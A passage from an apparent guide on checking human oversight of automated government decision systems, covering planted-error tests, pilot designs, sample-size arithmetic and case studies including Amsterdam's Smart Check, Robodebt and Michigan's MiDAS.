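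Staff should know that tests take place, but not which cases are tests. The planted errors should resemble real ones, such as a record from the wrong person, an old address or a missing history. They should also be rare, because reviewers will search much harder than in normal work if every third case contains an error. At a rate of one planted error per 100 cases, the agency needs 10,000 reviews to include 100 errors.

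#### One hundred errors, 35 corrections

Suppose the agency plants 50 outputs that wrongly recommend stopping a benefit and 50 that wrongly recommend continuing it. Reviewers correct 35 of the 100. The true correction rate for errors like these is probably between about 26% and 45%, so the agency can be fairly sure that its reviewers miss more than half.

Reviewers may correct one kind of error more often than the other, which the average would not show. If they corrected 25 of the wrongful approvals but only 10 of the wrongful stops, four out of five people whom the system wrongly picked out would lose their benefit despite the review. Allegheny's staff were similarly better at noticing scores that were too low than those that were too high.

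The agency should then find out why reviewers missed the other 65. According to Gaube and colleagues, successful error detection depends on whether people can detect the error at all, whether the reviewer has the skill to do so, and whether the available intervention works. The test records can help distinguish these causes. Perhaps in 30 cases the reviewer never opened the document that contradicted the output, in another 20 they opened it but did not recognise the problem, and in the last 15 they first judged correctly but changed their answer after seeing the recommendation. More training would help with the 20 but do little for the 15 where reviewers needed more confidence or less pressure.

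#### Correct outputs belong in the test too

Reviewers could correct all 100 planted errors by rejecting every output. The test should therefore also include cases with correct outputs, to measure how often reviewers wrongly change them.

Wrongful overrides matter because correct recommendations usually outnumber wrong ones. Suppose the system produces 10,000 recommendations a year and 500 are wrong. If reviewers correct 35% of the wrong ones, they fix 175 and leave 325. If they also override 1% of the 9,500 correct recommendations, they add 95 errors, for a total of 420, which is 80 fewer than without review. If they override 4%, they add 380 errors, for a total of 705, which is 205 more than without review.

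The break-even rate is about 1.8%, so the agency needs enough correct cases to distinguish 1% from 4%. One hundred cases are too few, but 1,000 would distinguish the two rates reasonably clearly. The agency must also consider how serious the errors are. A review that adds 200 small overpayments but prevents 100 people from losing their only income could still be worthwhile.

An agency that tests reviewers with planted errors can only plant mistakes it has thought of. Before anyone knew about the false zeros in Allegheny, a test there could have missed them. High test scores are evidence that reviewers catch familiar errors, but the agency still needs other checks for unfamiliar ones.

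### What an override rate can't tell you

Many agencies instead report how often staff override the system, because they can calculate this from their ordinary records. This rate is easy to misread. In the table, three hypothetical offices each review 10,000 outputs and override 500 of them, or 5%.

| | Office A | Office B | Office C |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Wrong outputs before review | 600 | 600 | 2,000 |
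| Wrong outputs corrected | 480 | 30 | 490 |
| Correct outputs wrongly changed | 20 | 470 | 10 |
| Share of wrong outputs corrected | 80% | 5% | 24.5% |
| Wrong decisions after review | 140 | 1,040 | 1,520 |

Office A has excellent reviewers. Office B's reviewers do no better than if they picked cases to override at random, and more decisions are wrong after their review than before it. In Office C, nearly every override is right, but the system makes so many errors that most go uncorrected. A manager who saw only the 5% override rate could not tell these offices apart.

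A very low override rate is equally ambiguous. If an excellent system makes 20 errors in 10,000 outputs and reviewers correct 19, the override rate is 0.19%. Reviewers who approve everything without reading it would have a rate of 0%, which is almost the same. So the 95% acceptance rate for VioGén's risk levels does not show by itself whether Spanish officers check them properly. Similarly, Allegheny's staff set aside 39% of mandatory flags, but that figure does not show whether they were right to do so.

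Override rates are still useful for deciding what to investigate. If the rate falls from 8% to 2% in a month, the model may have improved, or staff may have received a new target. If cases are assigned at random and one reviewer overrides 15% while colleagues override about 4%, somebody should read a sample of that reviewer's files. The reviewer may be careless, or may be the only one who checks the payroll records.

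## Running a pilot in which every case is checked by hand

Checking every case by hand during a pilot can reveal mistakes that nobody thought to insert deliberately as a test. What the agency learns depends largely on whether staff see the system's output before making their own judgement.

### Three designs

Suppose a benefits agency wants to try out a model that recommends paying or refusing each application.

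In a **silent run**, the model scores live applications, but nobody sees the scores. Staff decide the cases as usual, and the agency later compares their decisions with the scores. With little extra work, this shows how many applications the model would flag and whether it treats missing records as zeros, as Allegheny's tool did. However, the staff's decisions may be a poor guide to the right answer. If staff normally look closely at only 7% of applications, the agency has no reliable answer for the other 93%.

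In a **blind comparison**, staff fully assess every application without seeing the model's output. A senior official then reviews every case where staff and model disagree, plus a sample where they agree, because both can make the same mistake. This design costs the most, but it measures the error rate of the staff as well as the model. A model that gets 4% of applications wrong may seem unacceptable if the agency doesn't know that its staff get 7% wrong.

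In a **checked launch**, an official sees each recommendation and approves or changes it before it takes effect. Unlike the other designs, this can show how long reviews take and what staff misunderstand.

| Design | What it measures best | What it can't measure | Applicants' protection from the model's mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent run | Technical faults and number of flags | How staff respond to the output | Complete |
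| Blind comparison | Error rates of model and staff | How staff respond to the output | Complete, if officials settle disagreements on the evidence |
| Checked launch | Time per case and how staff use the output | The model's own error rate | Only as good as the reviewers |

It makes sense to use the designs in this order because each one exposes problems that would be more harmful in the next. An agency can also keep some blind cases in a checked launch by hiding the output from reviewers for a random tenth of applications. Canada's immigration department did something similar with its simplest visa files.

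#### Agreement after seeing the answer

When reviewers check every case in a pilot, the model's error rate looks lower than it is because they tend to accept the recommendations they see. Suppose the model gets 80 of 1,600 applications wrong. Reviewers who assess the applications without seeing the model's recommendations and find 90% of these errors will report 72, an error rate of 4.5%. Reviewers who see the recommendations first and notice only 35% of the errors will report 28, a rate of 1.75%. The second rate is less than half the first for the same model, and the agency may take it as a reason to review less.

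#### Unflagged cases

Staff also need to check the unflagged cases. In the invented example of 10,000 benefit requests, these included the 40 frauds the model missed.

Checking every request also helps the agency set the review threshold. Once it has an answer for all 10,000 requests, it can count the wrong flags and missed cases that any threshold would have produced. If it checks only the flagged requests, it can work out the effect of raising the threshold but not of lowering it.

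### How many clean cases are enough

Suppose staff check 1,600 applications and find no errors. The true error rate may still be above zero, since a few errors could have stayed out of the pilot by luck. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent cases are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The agency wants the rate at which so lucky a result would happen only 5% of the time:

**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05**

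When *p* is small, the answer is very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With 1,600 clean cases, the agency can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 3/1,600, or 0.19%.

This limit applies to applicants as a whole. If only 80 of the 1,600 have a legal guardian, the limit for that group is 3/80, or 3.75%. Suppose the agency handles 100,000 applications a year, 5,000 of them from people with guardians. Both limits then equal about 188 errors a year, so the pilot can't rule out that nearly all the errors fall on people with guardians.

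To bring the group's limit down to 0.19%, staff would have to check 1,600 of its cases. Since the group makes up 5% of applications, they would have to check 32,000 applications in the order they arrive. It would take less work to collect extra cases from the group, perhaps from other offices, and report its results separately.

Missed fraud needs a separate calculation, because the relevant *n* is the number of fraudulent cases. If 2% of the 1,600 applications are fraudulent, the pilot contains only 32 such cases. Even if the model flags all of them, it could still be missing up to about 9% of fraud. Lowering this limit to 1% would require the model to flag all of 300 fraudulent cases, which means reviewing about 15,000 applications.

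The 3/*n* rule applies only when staff find no errors. One error raises the upper limit on the error rate to about 4.7/*n*, which is 0.30% for 1,600 cases, and two raise it to about 6.3/*n*, or 0.39%. The rule also assumes that reviewers notice every error. If they notice only 35%, finding none in 1,600 cases puts the upper limit at 0.54%, not 0.19%.

Random cases are a poor way to find faults in rarely used rules. If a coding mistake affects one household in 5,000, there is a 73% chance that it will affect none of the 1,600 applications. Programmers should test such rules on cases they construct or select for the purpose.

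### What to settle before the first case

An agency that defines success after seeing the results can make almost any pilot look successful. It should settle four things in advance and publish them if it can.

The agency needs to define separate categories of error, because a payment that is £3 too low should not count the same as a refusal that leaves someone without an income. It can test its definitions by having two officials apply them to 50 old files. If the officials disagree about six files, or 12%, the pilot can't reliably measure an error rate of 2%.

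The agency must also choose which groups to compare and make sure it will have the data. DWP tests its advances model for unequal treatment only on characteristics it knows for at least 70% of the people concerned. Too few of the claimants flagged by the model had answered DWP's optional equality questions, so age was the only legally protected characteristic DWP could test. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, quotes Amnesty International's complaint that DWP may have created systems "untestable for discrimination". This gap in the data is hard to fix after a pilot, because the people who didn't answer may differ from those who did.

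Stopping rules should cover failure as well as success. For example, the agency could pause the pilot whenever the model causes a wrongful refusal of someone's only income, end it after ten serious errors, and declare success only after the planned number of cases. Without a fixed number, managers can keep trying until they get a lucky run. A model with a 1% error rate has only a 5% chance of handling 300 cases without an error, but if managers start again after each failure, the chance of at least one error-free run in five attempts is 22%.

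Restarting the pilot is reasonable if programmers have found and fixed what went wrong. The count must then return to zero, because results from the old version are weak evidence about the new one. Australia's department is still arguing over its aged-care tool, partly because the trials it cites tested earlier versions.

The agency should decide who can end the pilot. Front-line managers should be able to pause it immediately, without proving that the model is at fault, because in Europe a refusal during a pilot has the same legal effect as any other refusal. Someone who did not build the model and whose budget does not depend on it should decide whether the pilot has succeeded.

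### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam ran an unusually careful pilot of a welfare algorithm and then abandoned the project. City staff screen applications for social assistance and pass those that may contain mistakes to an investigator, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant to a meeting and visit their home. The city built a machine-learning model, Smart Check, to take over the screening.

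The most detailed account is *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* by Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that had previously examined welfare algorithms elsewhere in Europe. Amsterdam gave Lighthouse the code and documents, and ran Lighthouse's tests on personal data that the city could not legally share.

The city wanted to investigate fewer people, reject a higher share of those it investigated, avoid bias against vulnerable groups and outperform its caseworkers. The Pulitzer Center, a nonprofit journalism organisation, adds that the city was not trying to catch as many fraudsters as possible.

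Smart Check used 15 pieces of information about each applicant and their application, none of which explicitly referred to gender or ethnic background. It was an explainable boosting machine, a model that adds up separate contributions from its inputs so people can see what raised a score. It flagged applications that scored above 0.56. According to the Municipality of Amsterdam's entry in the Dutch algorithm register, an enforcement employee would check whether the model had correctly labelled each application as worth investigating or not.

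The training data was weaker than these safeguards. It came from past investigations, and more than half of those cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas staff normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city also admitted that the label was open to interpretation.

#### A test without consequences

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-investigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports published figures for the original model, and how fair the model appears in them depends heavily on the definition of fairness.

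| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---:|---:|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, because it wanted the burden of needless investigations to fall evenly. By this measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely than Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one.

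But when the model did flag someone, it was wrong more often about Dutch applicants. An agency that chose its measure after seeing this table could have reported bias against either group.

The caseworkers were biased too, but in different ways. They wrongly investigated women more often than men, and seem to have wrongly investigated non-Dutch applicants less often than Dutch ones. Without this comparison, the city would not have known that the original model was more biased overall against vulnerable groups than the process it was meant to replace.

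#### The repair

The city then changed how much each past case counted in training. Among people who had needed investigation, it gave more weight to those with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western nationality. It did the reverse for people who had not needed investigation. This weakened the link in the data between non-Western nationality and a need for investigation, and the gap in wrong flags between the two groups almost disappeared.

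Other gaps grew, both between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in how often a flag was wrong and between full-time parents and other people in wrongful flags. Lighthouse explains that some of this is mathematically unavoidable. If the true share of applications worth investigating differs between two groups, making the model fairer by one measure generally makes it less fair by another.

#### Three months of live use

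Paul de Koning, a consultant who managed the pilot, believed that promising early results had vindicated the team's approach, according to the Pulitzer Center. Lighthouse reports that the live pilot ran from June to August 2023, while the city's register entry lists April to July. The model screened every incoming application, and its flags could now lead to real investigations.

The bias returned in the opposite direction. The model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also didn't make the process more efficient, because the city carried out more investigations but the applications it investigated were hardly any more likely to warrant investigation than those caseworkers chose. In late November 2023, the city announced it would shelve the project.

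A far larger share of the training cases than of the real applications deserved investigation, so the threshold of 0.56 was probably too low and led to too many investigations. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have fixed this by raising the threshold. The reversed bias is harder to explain.

Some of the difference may have been due to chance, depending on how many people the pilot covered. Suppose a model wrongly flagged 80 of 800 men and 98 of 800 women. Women would be about 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged, but a gap at least that large would arise about 15% of the time even if the model treated both groups equally. If the city had fixed the sample size in advance, it would have known how large a gap it could reliably detect.

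The city also could not directly compare Smart Check with caseworkers on the same applications, because the model completely replaced their screening during the pilot. It could compare the model only with earlier results for caseworkers, and the mix of applicants might have changed since then. If caseworkers had also screened a random fifth of applications without seeing the model's results, the city could have seen whether they too were now flagging more women.

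Lighthouse describes no second test without consequences for applicants between the model's repair and the live pilot. The lack of such a test was probably the most serious omission. Running the repaired model on new applications for three months without acting on the results could have revealed the same problems, and nobody would have had to hand over bank statements.

Stopping the pilot was still a sound decision, because the model had missed its main aims and the city did not know why. But stopping did not make the process fair, since the city went back to caseworkers who had their own record of wrongly investigating women. An agency that tests a model this thoroughly and rejects it should also use what it learned about its staff.

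### Two pilots in California

Los Angeles County began piloting a child-welfare model in August 2021 and later adopted it. The model estimates the risk that a child under investigation will enter foster care within 24 months (Putnam-Hornstein, Vaithianathan and colleagues, *Los Angeles County Risk Stratification Model*). In three of the county's offices, it marked the riskiest 10% of new investigations for "enhanced support" and notified the supervisor. This was meant to direct experienced staff and community services to complicated cases, because many investigators and supervisors were new.

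The developers deliberately placed the model between decision points. Someone had decided to investigate before the notification arrived, and the notification contained no recommendation to remove a child or close a case. Supervisors got an updated summary of the family's history for every open investigation, flagged or not, so they had some chance of noticing a serious case with a low score. However, nobody reassessed all the unflagged cases to see what the model had missed.

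#### Checks before the launch

The team compared the model's inputs with the original records for 42 referrals. It chose 11 at random and 31 because they involved rare events, such as a court ending a parent's legal rights. After installing the model on the county's servers, the team checked another 32 random referrals and corrected the inconsistencies it found. A check like this on the live system might have revealed Allegheny's false zeros much sooner. But the sample was small enough that even if all 32 referrals had no inconsistencies, a fault could still have affected up to about 9% of referrals.

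The accuracy figures come from past cases that the developers kept out of the training data. Of the children the model would have marked for enhanced support, 56.9% entered foster care within two years, compared with 13.8% of all investigated children. The model would have marked 40.8% of all the children who entered care.

| Group | Children in the test | Share of marked children who entered care | Share of children entering care whom the model marked |
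|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Black | 12,497 | 58.0% | 48.4% |
| Hispanic | 41,950 | 56.2% | 37.2% |
| White | 7,274 | 53.3% | 41.8% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 1,951 | 67.7% | 38.4% |

A mark meant roughly the same thing for the three largest groups, but the model found a larger share of the Black children who entered care. Black families therefore benefit most if enhanced support means quicker access to services, but bear more of the burden if it means closer surveillance.

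The test included only 85 Native American children, so Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues reported no separate results for them. If the model flagged a tenth of them, that would be eight or nine children, far too few to show whether its flags were reliable. Leaving out the figures was reasonable, but the test therefore gave no evidence that the model worked for this group.

The developers reported these results themselves, though colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University independently confirmed the figures by race. The results also overstate how much harm the model could help prevent, because about a third of the children who entered care did so as a result of the current investigation, which left little time for extra support to make a difference.

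#### Why one tool survived

According to The Markup, California spent three years from 2016 piloting a tool meant to prioritise the highest-risk calls to its child-abuse hotlines, then moved away from it, and a state report on the tool was unfavourable. Los Angeles County announced in 2024 that it would keep its own tool permanently.

The tools' different roles may explain part of this. A hotline score can influence whether an investigator visits a family, so a biased score can bring families into the system. The Los Angeles tool affects only families the county is already investigating, and the families it marks are supposed to get help.

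California's report considered whether children would be safer, whereas the main finding Los Angeles cited for its decision was that bias had not increased. That finding would also be expected from a tool that had no effect. The county could have tested whether enhanced support works by introducing it first in randomly chosen offices and comparing later injuries and foster-care placements there with those in the other offices. Three offices are too few for a precise answer, but a gradual expansion could have added more.

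Los Angeles also used its model to look for families that staff should have left alone, and other agencies could do the same. Most pilots look only for people the system should have flagged. Los Angeles selected recent investigations involving Black children where the predicted risk was low and staff had found no abuse or neglect. Reviewers read a sample to see whether the hotline could safely have referred those families to community services instead.

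### Britain's test on Universal Credit claims

DWP is testing whether AI can help choose which existing Universal Credit claims its staff review. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported on 19 November that DWP says staff will make all the decisions. Researchers warned that the model could disadvantage some claimants, and the report also describes concerns about transparency and stress.

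The reviews are part of Targeted Case Review, a programme that looks for incorrect payments in existing claims. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) explains that an agent looks through the claim, requests evidence and interviews the claimant. Agents may offer extra support, or pause the review if the claimant is in hospital. Until now, rules based on data analysis have selected most of the cases. The National Audit Office also found that DWP was developing a model to help detect and correct fraud and error in Universal Credit claims, probably the one it is now testing.

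Four weeks before the news report, a minister told MPs that DWP does not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation" (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). This is compatible with the news report, because a Targeted Case Review checks whether a claim is correct rather than investigating fraud. But people whom a model selects for review still have to find documents and attend an interview. The MP had also asked for referral and outcome rates by protected characteristic, which the answer did not give.

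If staff check only the claims the model selects, this is not a full manual review, and DWP won't learn how many incorrect claims the model missed or whether the old rules would have done better.

DWP could test this on the claims it already picks at random for Targeted Case Review to look for new types of error. The model would score these claims, but the agents wouldn't see the scores. Suppose the agents reviewed 2,000 random claims and found errors in 200. If the 200 claims with the highest scores included 60 of the incorrect ones, the model would have a precision of 30%, three times the base rate, and would have missed 140 incorrect claims. DWP could also apply its existing rules to the same 2,000 claims and see which method found more errors. No claimant would face an extra review, because agents would be examining these claims anyway.

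It could also use the random claims to compare groups, but only if it knows enough about the claimants. The gaps in its equality data for the advances model are a reason to collect better data for this test before expanding it.

DWP has experience of expanding gradually. Targeted Case Review began in February 2022 with seven agents at one site, and had 3,100 at 25 sites by April 2024. In *DWP's approach to innovation*, published in October 2026, the National Audit Office found that DWP uses test-and-learn methods to refine new ideas before scaling them up, but should apply good practice more consistently. For this model, good practice would include publishing the error definitions, the groups DWP will compare and the results that would lead it to stop.

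## Deciding when full review can end

Few agencies have the resources to check every case by hand after a pilot, so they have to decide how much review to drop. Australia's welfare department and Michigan's unemployment agency both dropped too much too soon, removing checks that would have caught errors. Both were also applying a rule that produced wrong decisions even when staff followed it carefully.

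### Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services (DHS) paid benefits through its Centrelink program. Many of those benefits depend on how much a person earns each fortnight. To find overpayments, DHS compared the earnings people had declared with the income their employers had reported to the tax office, usually for a whole year.

#### What staff used to check

The comparison produced about 300,000 discrepancies a year, according to the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman's report, *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017). DHS had enough staff to investigate the 20,000 highest-risk discrepancies. A compliance officer looked through the file, contacted the person and asked for payslips. If that didn't settle the matter, the officer used legal powers to get fortnightly payroll records from the employer.

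Officers could instead spread the annual income evenly over the period, which is called **income averaging**, but only after they had tried every other way of finding out the person's actual earnings. The method is accurate for people with steady earnings but can be badly wrong for others. Suppose a student earns A$26,000 in six months of full-time work, then claims a benefit for six months and earns nothing. If her employer reported the job as lasting all year, averaging gives her an income of A$1,000 in each of 26 fortnights. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, she appears to have been overpaid by A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights she was on the benefit, and she is billed for A$5,850 that she doesn't owe.

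#### A pilot that could not stop the launch

The government announced the new scheme, later known as Robodebt, in its May 2015 budget, with a planned start on 1 July. In May and June, DHS ran a pilot in which staff handled the cases of 2,600 people manually. The pilot's final report is dated 25 August, eight weeks after the scheme started.

Almost 70% of the pilot cases ended in a debt, averaging A$2,546. Only 45 people appealed, which was below the usual rate. That low rate may have been falsely reassuring, because just 40% had contacted DHS after the first letter, and people who never saw the letter were unlikely to appeal.

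The royal commission that investigated the scheme, by contrast, concluded that the pilot's results were alarming. The campaign group Self Employed Australia includes this conclusion in *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, its selection from the commission's 2023 report. If 60% of people did not respond once the scheme ran at full scale, DHS would use averaging to raise debts against them, and those debts would probably be inaccurate. DHS staff drafted a briefing on the pilot for the head of the department, but a manager stopped it, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023).

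#### From 20,000 a year to 20,000 a week

From July 2015, staff worked through 100,000 cases by hand, but no longer asked employers for payroll records. If someone didn't reply within 21 days, or replied incompletely, the officer averaged the tax data. An online system then took over most of the officers' work. DHS released about 1,000 cases into it in July 2016 and began sending 20,000 letters a week in September, so it was contacting as many people in a week as its officers had once investigated in a year.

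barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), a law blog's copy of the commission's overview, describes what the change removed. People now had to disprove the tax data themselves, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier, although DHS's own website had told them to keep payslips for six months. DHS deliberately left the compliance team's phone number out of the letters so that people would respond online. It had not properly evaluated either the pilot or the manual program. By late January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

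Before the scheme, DHS left about 280,000 discrepancies a year unexamined, which was a real problem. But the commission said the 20,000 cases that staff did examine had probably already yielded most of the money. Glenn says the 100,000 manual cases were generally riskier than those that followed, so the online system probably handled more people who owed nothing. So even a good result from the manual phase would have been weak evidence about the cases DHS automated next.

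#### What it cost to undo

The government stopped raising debts solely from averaged tax data in November 2019. It later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled another A$1.751 billion in debts. It also settled a class action for A$112 million.

That settlement did not take account of what the royal commission later uncovered. In June 2026 a judge approved a further A$548.5 million, of which about 125,000 people will share A$475 million, or A$3,800 each on average (SBS News, *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved*, 2026). The payments are due before the end of 2026 (AAP, *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*). In September, Parliament passed the law that protects the payments from tax and benefit deductions (OPAX, *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026*, 2026).

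### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

The $52 million Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) handled the state's unemployment insurance claims. Government Technology reports that it made fraud findings without human backup from 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015, in cases going back as far as 2007. According to Bridge Michigan, the state later acknowledged that nobody had checked the computer's conclusions and that large fines had been imposed automatically.

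The best-known figure about MiDAS, an error rate of 93%, comes from an early review of some of the cases, reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency finished its review in August 2017 and published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| How the agency made the fraud finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
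|---|---:|---:|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

In most of the reversed cases, people had received money they weren't entitled to but had not meant to cheat. Fraud requires intent, and a mismatch between two wage records is poor evidence of it. An official could at least have phoned the claimants to ask what they had intended.

The gap between 85% and 44% suggests that investigators helped, but it doesn't measure how much, because the cases they handled may have been different from the start. Even with investigators, the error rate was a striking 44%.

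Staff review resumed in August 2015, before any settlement, and a federal lawsuit then made it harder to abandon again. *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017), from the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, describes the February 2017 agreement, in which the agency committed to the practices it had adopted since 2015. It would get wage records showing what a person earned in a particular week, send fraud findings by post as well as email, and delay collection while an appeal was pending.

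Compensation took much longer. The state announced a $20 million class-action settlement in October 2022 (State of Michigan, 2022), and a judge gave final approval 15 months later. By then the claimants had waited nearly nine years, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024).

### Missing checks and an unlawful rule

Michigan's records show how much of the damage came from missing checks and how much from a bad rule. By May 2017 the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency had reviewed 14,454 fraud cases in which staff had taken some part, and had reversed 6,872 of them. The agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) lists the reasons for the reversals.

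In 72% of the reversals, or about 4,950 cases, the agency had averaged a person's wages over three months and concluded that the person had worked in weeks when they claimed benefits. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this practice. In another 20%, or about 1,370 cases, the agency contacted the claimant and got new information, or found that there had been no overpayment. A more careful reviewer could have caught many of those 1,370 mistakes at the time, but would have upheld most of the 4,950 because they followed the agency's own method.

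Robodebt had the same combination. The online system dropped the request to the employer. Restoring it would have corrected the case of the student in the example, because the employer's reply would have shown that she earned nothing while on benefits. But officers also averaged income in the 100,000 manual cases, where they calculated each debt themselves. Australian law bases these benefits on actual fortnightly income, so averaging can support a debt only if other evidence shows that the person's earnings were steady. The government's Solicitor-General said so in September 2019, and the Federal Court made a declaration to the same effect that November.

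The government could have separated the two problems in early 2017, when newspapers were reporting many complaints. The minister responsible added a manual step before the system could average anyone's income, and DHS paused averaging for some cases until August. Averaging then continued for more than two years. The manual step may have caught some faults, such as duplicated employers, but it could not make a debt based on averaged income lawful.

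An ordinary audit would not have found the legal problem either. In April 2017, after finding that the system followed the department's business rules, Glenn concluded that the debts were accurate given the information DHS had when it made each decision. The royal commission later found that two departments had acted to deceive the Ombudsman's office during that investigation. Even without the deception, an auditor who checks only whether the system follows the rules will not discover that a rule is unlawful.

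Before ending full review, an agency can give a few dozen approved decisions to a lawyer from outside the project and ask whether the evidence in each file would satisfy a tribunal. If careful reviewers who follow the manual keep producing decisions that fail this test, the agency has to change the manual, because additional reviewers would only apply the same manual to more people.

### Exit criteria

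**Exit criteria** are the results a system must achieve before staff stop checking every case. The agency should write them, along with its stopping rules, before the pilot begins. The table compares example criteria with what DHS knew, or could easily have found out, before its online system launched.

| Criterion | Evidence at DHS |
|---|---|
| Independent lawyers confirm that the decision rule is lawful | In-house lawyers in the Department of Social Services warned in 2014 that averaging might not be |
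| At least 98% of the system's results match a manual calculation | In a 2014 analysis, just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the manual figure |
| At least 80% of people respond to the first letter | About 40% did |
| Members of the public can complete the online form correctly | DHS had not tested the screens with users |

Robodebt would have failed all four. The 95% figure probably includes some trivial differences, but even if half were trivial, nearly half of the debts would have been materially wrong.

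The criteria should also include the upper limit on the pilot's own error rate and the reviewers' score on planted errors. A system that fails any criterion should stay under full review, however well it does on the others. If the results were averaged, a system with an unlawful rule could pass because it was fast and popular.

The launch date must also be movable for the criteria to work. DHS began its pilot weeks before the scheme's announced start date, when the government had already included the savings in its budget. A pilot in that position can improve the letters but is unlikely to delay the scheme.

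### Which cases to release first

Glenn recommended that DHS evaluate the system fully before expanding it, and then expand it in stages. The first stage should cover cases where a mistake does little harm and is easy to reverse, such as approvals of small payments or changes of address. Refusals, debts and reductions can follow once the agency has seen how the system performs on these cases.

The agency should end full review only for the types of case that the pilot covered. If the pilot included only employees with one job, it provides little evidence about how the system handles people with three casual jobs, even if their claims are for the same benefit and the same amount.

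Staff should keep reviewing some outcomes permanently. Findings of fraud are the clearest example, because they depend on intent and carry penalties. Staff should also keep reviewing any decision that takes away someone's only income and any debt above a fixed amount. These decisions are usually a small share of the total, so the agency can have staff review all of them and still end most of its manual work.

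People in special-needs categories may also need permanent review, and the software has to enforce it. DHS intended to keep people it had identified as vulnerable out of the fully automated process, but a small number went through it in the pilot and in July 2016. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the agency document every such exclusion and write it into the technical specification. It also recommended ending the automatic expiry of vulnerability markers. Staff should have to speak to the person before removing a marker, because an illness can continue after the marker's expiry date.

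For everything else, a permanent random audit replaces full review. Auditors should work from the original evidence without seeing the system's result. In Robodebt, they would have needed the payroll records, because checking against the averaged figure would have confirmed nearly every debt.

### From 100% to 20% to 5%

Suppose an agency decides 10,000 ordinary cases a month, while staff review severe cases separately and in full. The error rate in the pilot was 1%. The agency checks every ordinary case for three months, then a random 20% for six months, and 5% from then on. The 20% stage should last long enough to include events such as the annual change in benefit rates, which often bring new errors.

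Suppose the error rate then rises to 3%. To detect this, the agency counts the errors in each batch of 500 checked cases and raises an alarm if there are ten or more. A batch contains five errors on average at an error rate of 1% and sets off the alarm about 3% of the time, compared with 15 errors and about 93% of the time at a rate of 3%. The next table shows what happens while staff work through the first batch after the rise, assuming auditors find every error in the cases they check and the agency corrects it.

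| Share checked | Time to check 500 cases | Cases decided in that time | Faulty decisions | Corrected | Not corrected |
|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 1 day | 500 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| 20% | 1 week | 2,500 | 75 | 15 | 60 |
| 5% | 1 month | 10,000 | 300 | 15 | 285 |

Cutting the audit rate from 20% to 5% saves 1,500 checks a month, but nearly five times as many faulty decisions get through before the agency is likely to notice. About 95 of the 285 faulty decisions would have got through in an ordinary month anyway, because a 5% audit misses most errors that occur at the normal rate.

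Whether 285 mistakes are acceptable depends on their consequences. If each is a £10 underpayment that the agency can correct later, they probably are. If each is a wrongful debt of £2,500, the agency will have billed people for more than £700,000 they don't owe, and it should stay at 20% or send those cases to permanent review.

The real numbers will often be worse. The rise may begin in the middle of a batch, and the earlier cases then make it harder to detect. Auditors also need time to get evidence. If they take two weeks to finish a monthly batch, about 140 more faulty decisions go uncorrected while they work.

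#### Careless full review can be worse than a careful audit

The zero in the table is correct only if reviewers catch every error. If they notice only 35% of errors, they will find about five in a day's batch at the higher error rate, which is the number the agency expects when nothing is wrong. The alarm then goes off in only about 4% of batches, so it would take 24 working days on average, and around 230 faulty decisions would get past the reviewers in that time. A careful audit of 20% of decisions would probably raise the alarm after 60 faulty decisions had got through.

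A lower alarm level would help, but the agency would choose one only if it knew how much its reviewers missed. It should therefore run a small blind audit during full review too.

#### Small groups

The overall error rate may barely change when errors rise in one group. Suppose people with casual jobs make up 5% of cases, or 500 a month, and the error rate rises from 1% to 3% for them alone. The overall rate rises only from 1% to 1.1%. A 5% audit checks 25 of these people a month, so it takes 20 months to complete a batch of 500 for the group. By then, 285 people in the group have received faulty decisions that nobody corrected. If auditors check 100 a month instead, they complete the batch in five months, and the number falls to 60. The extra 75 checks a month are worthwhile if the system is likely to make errors about that group.

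#### False alarms

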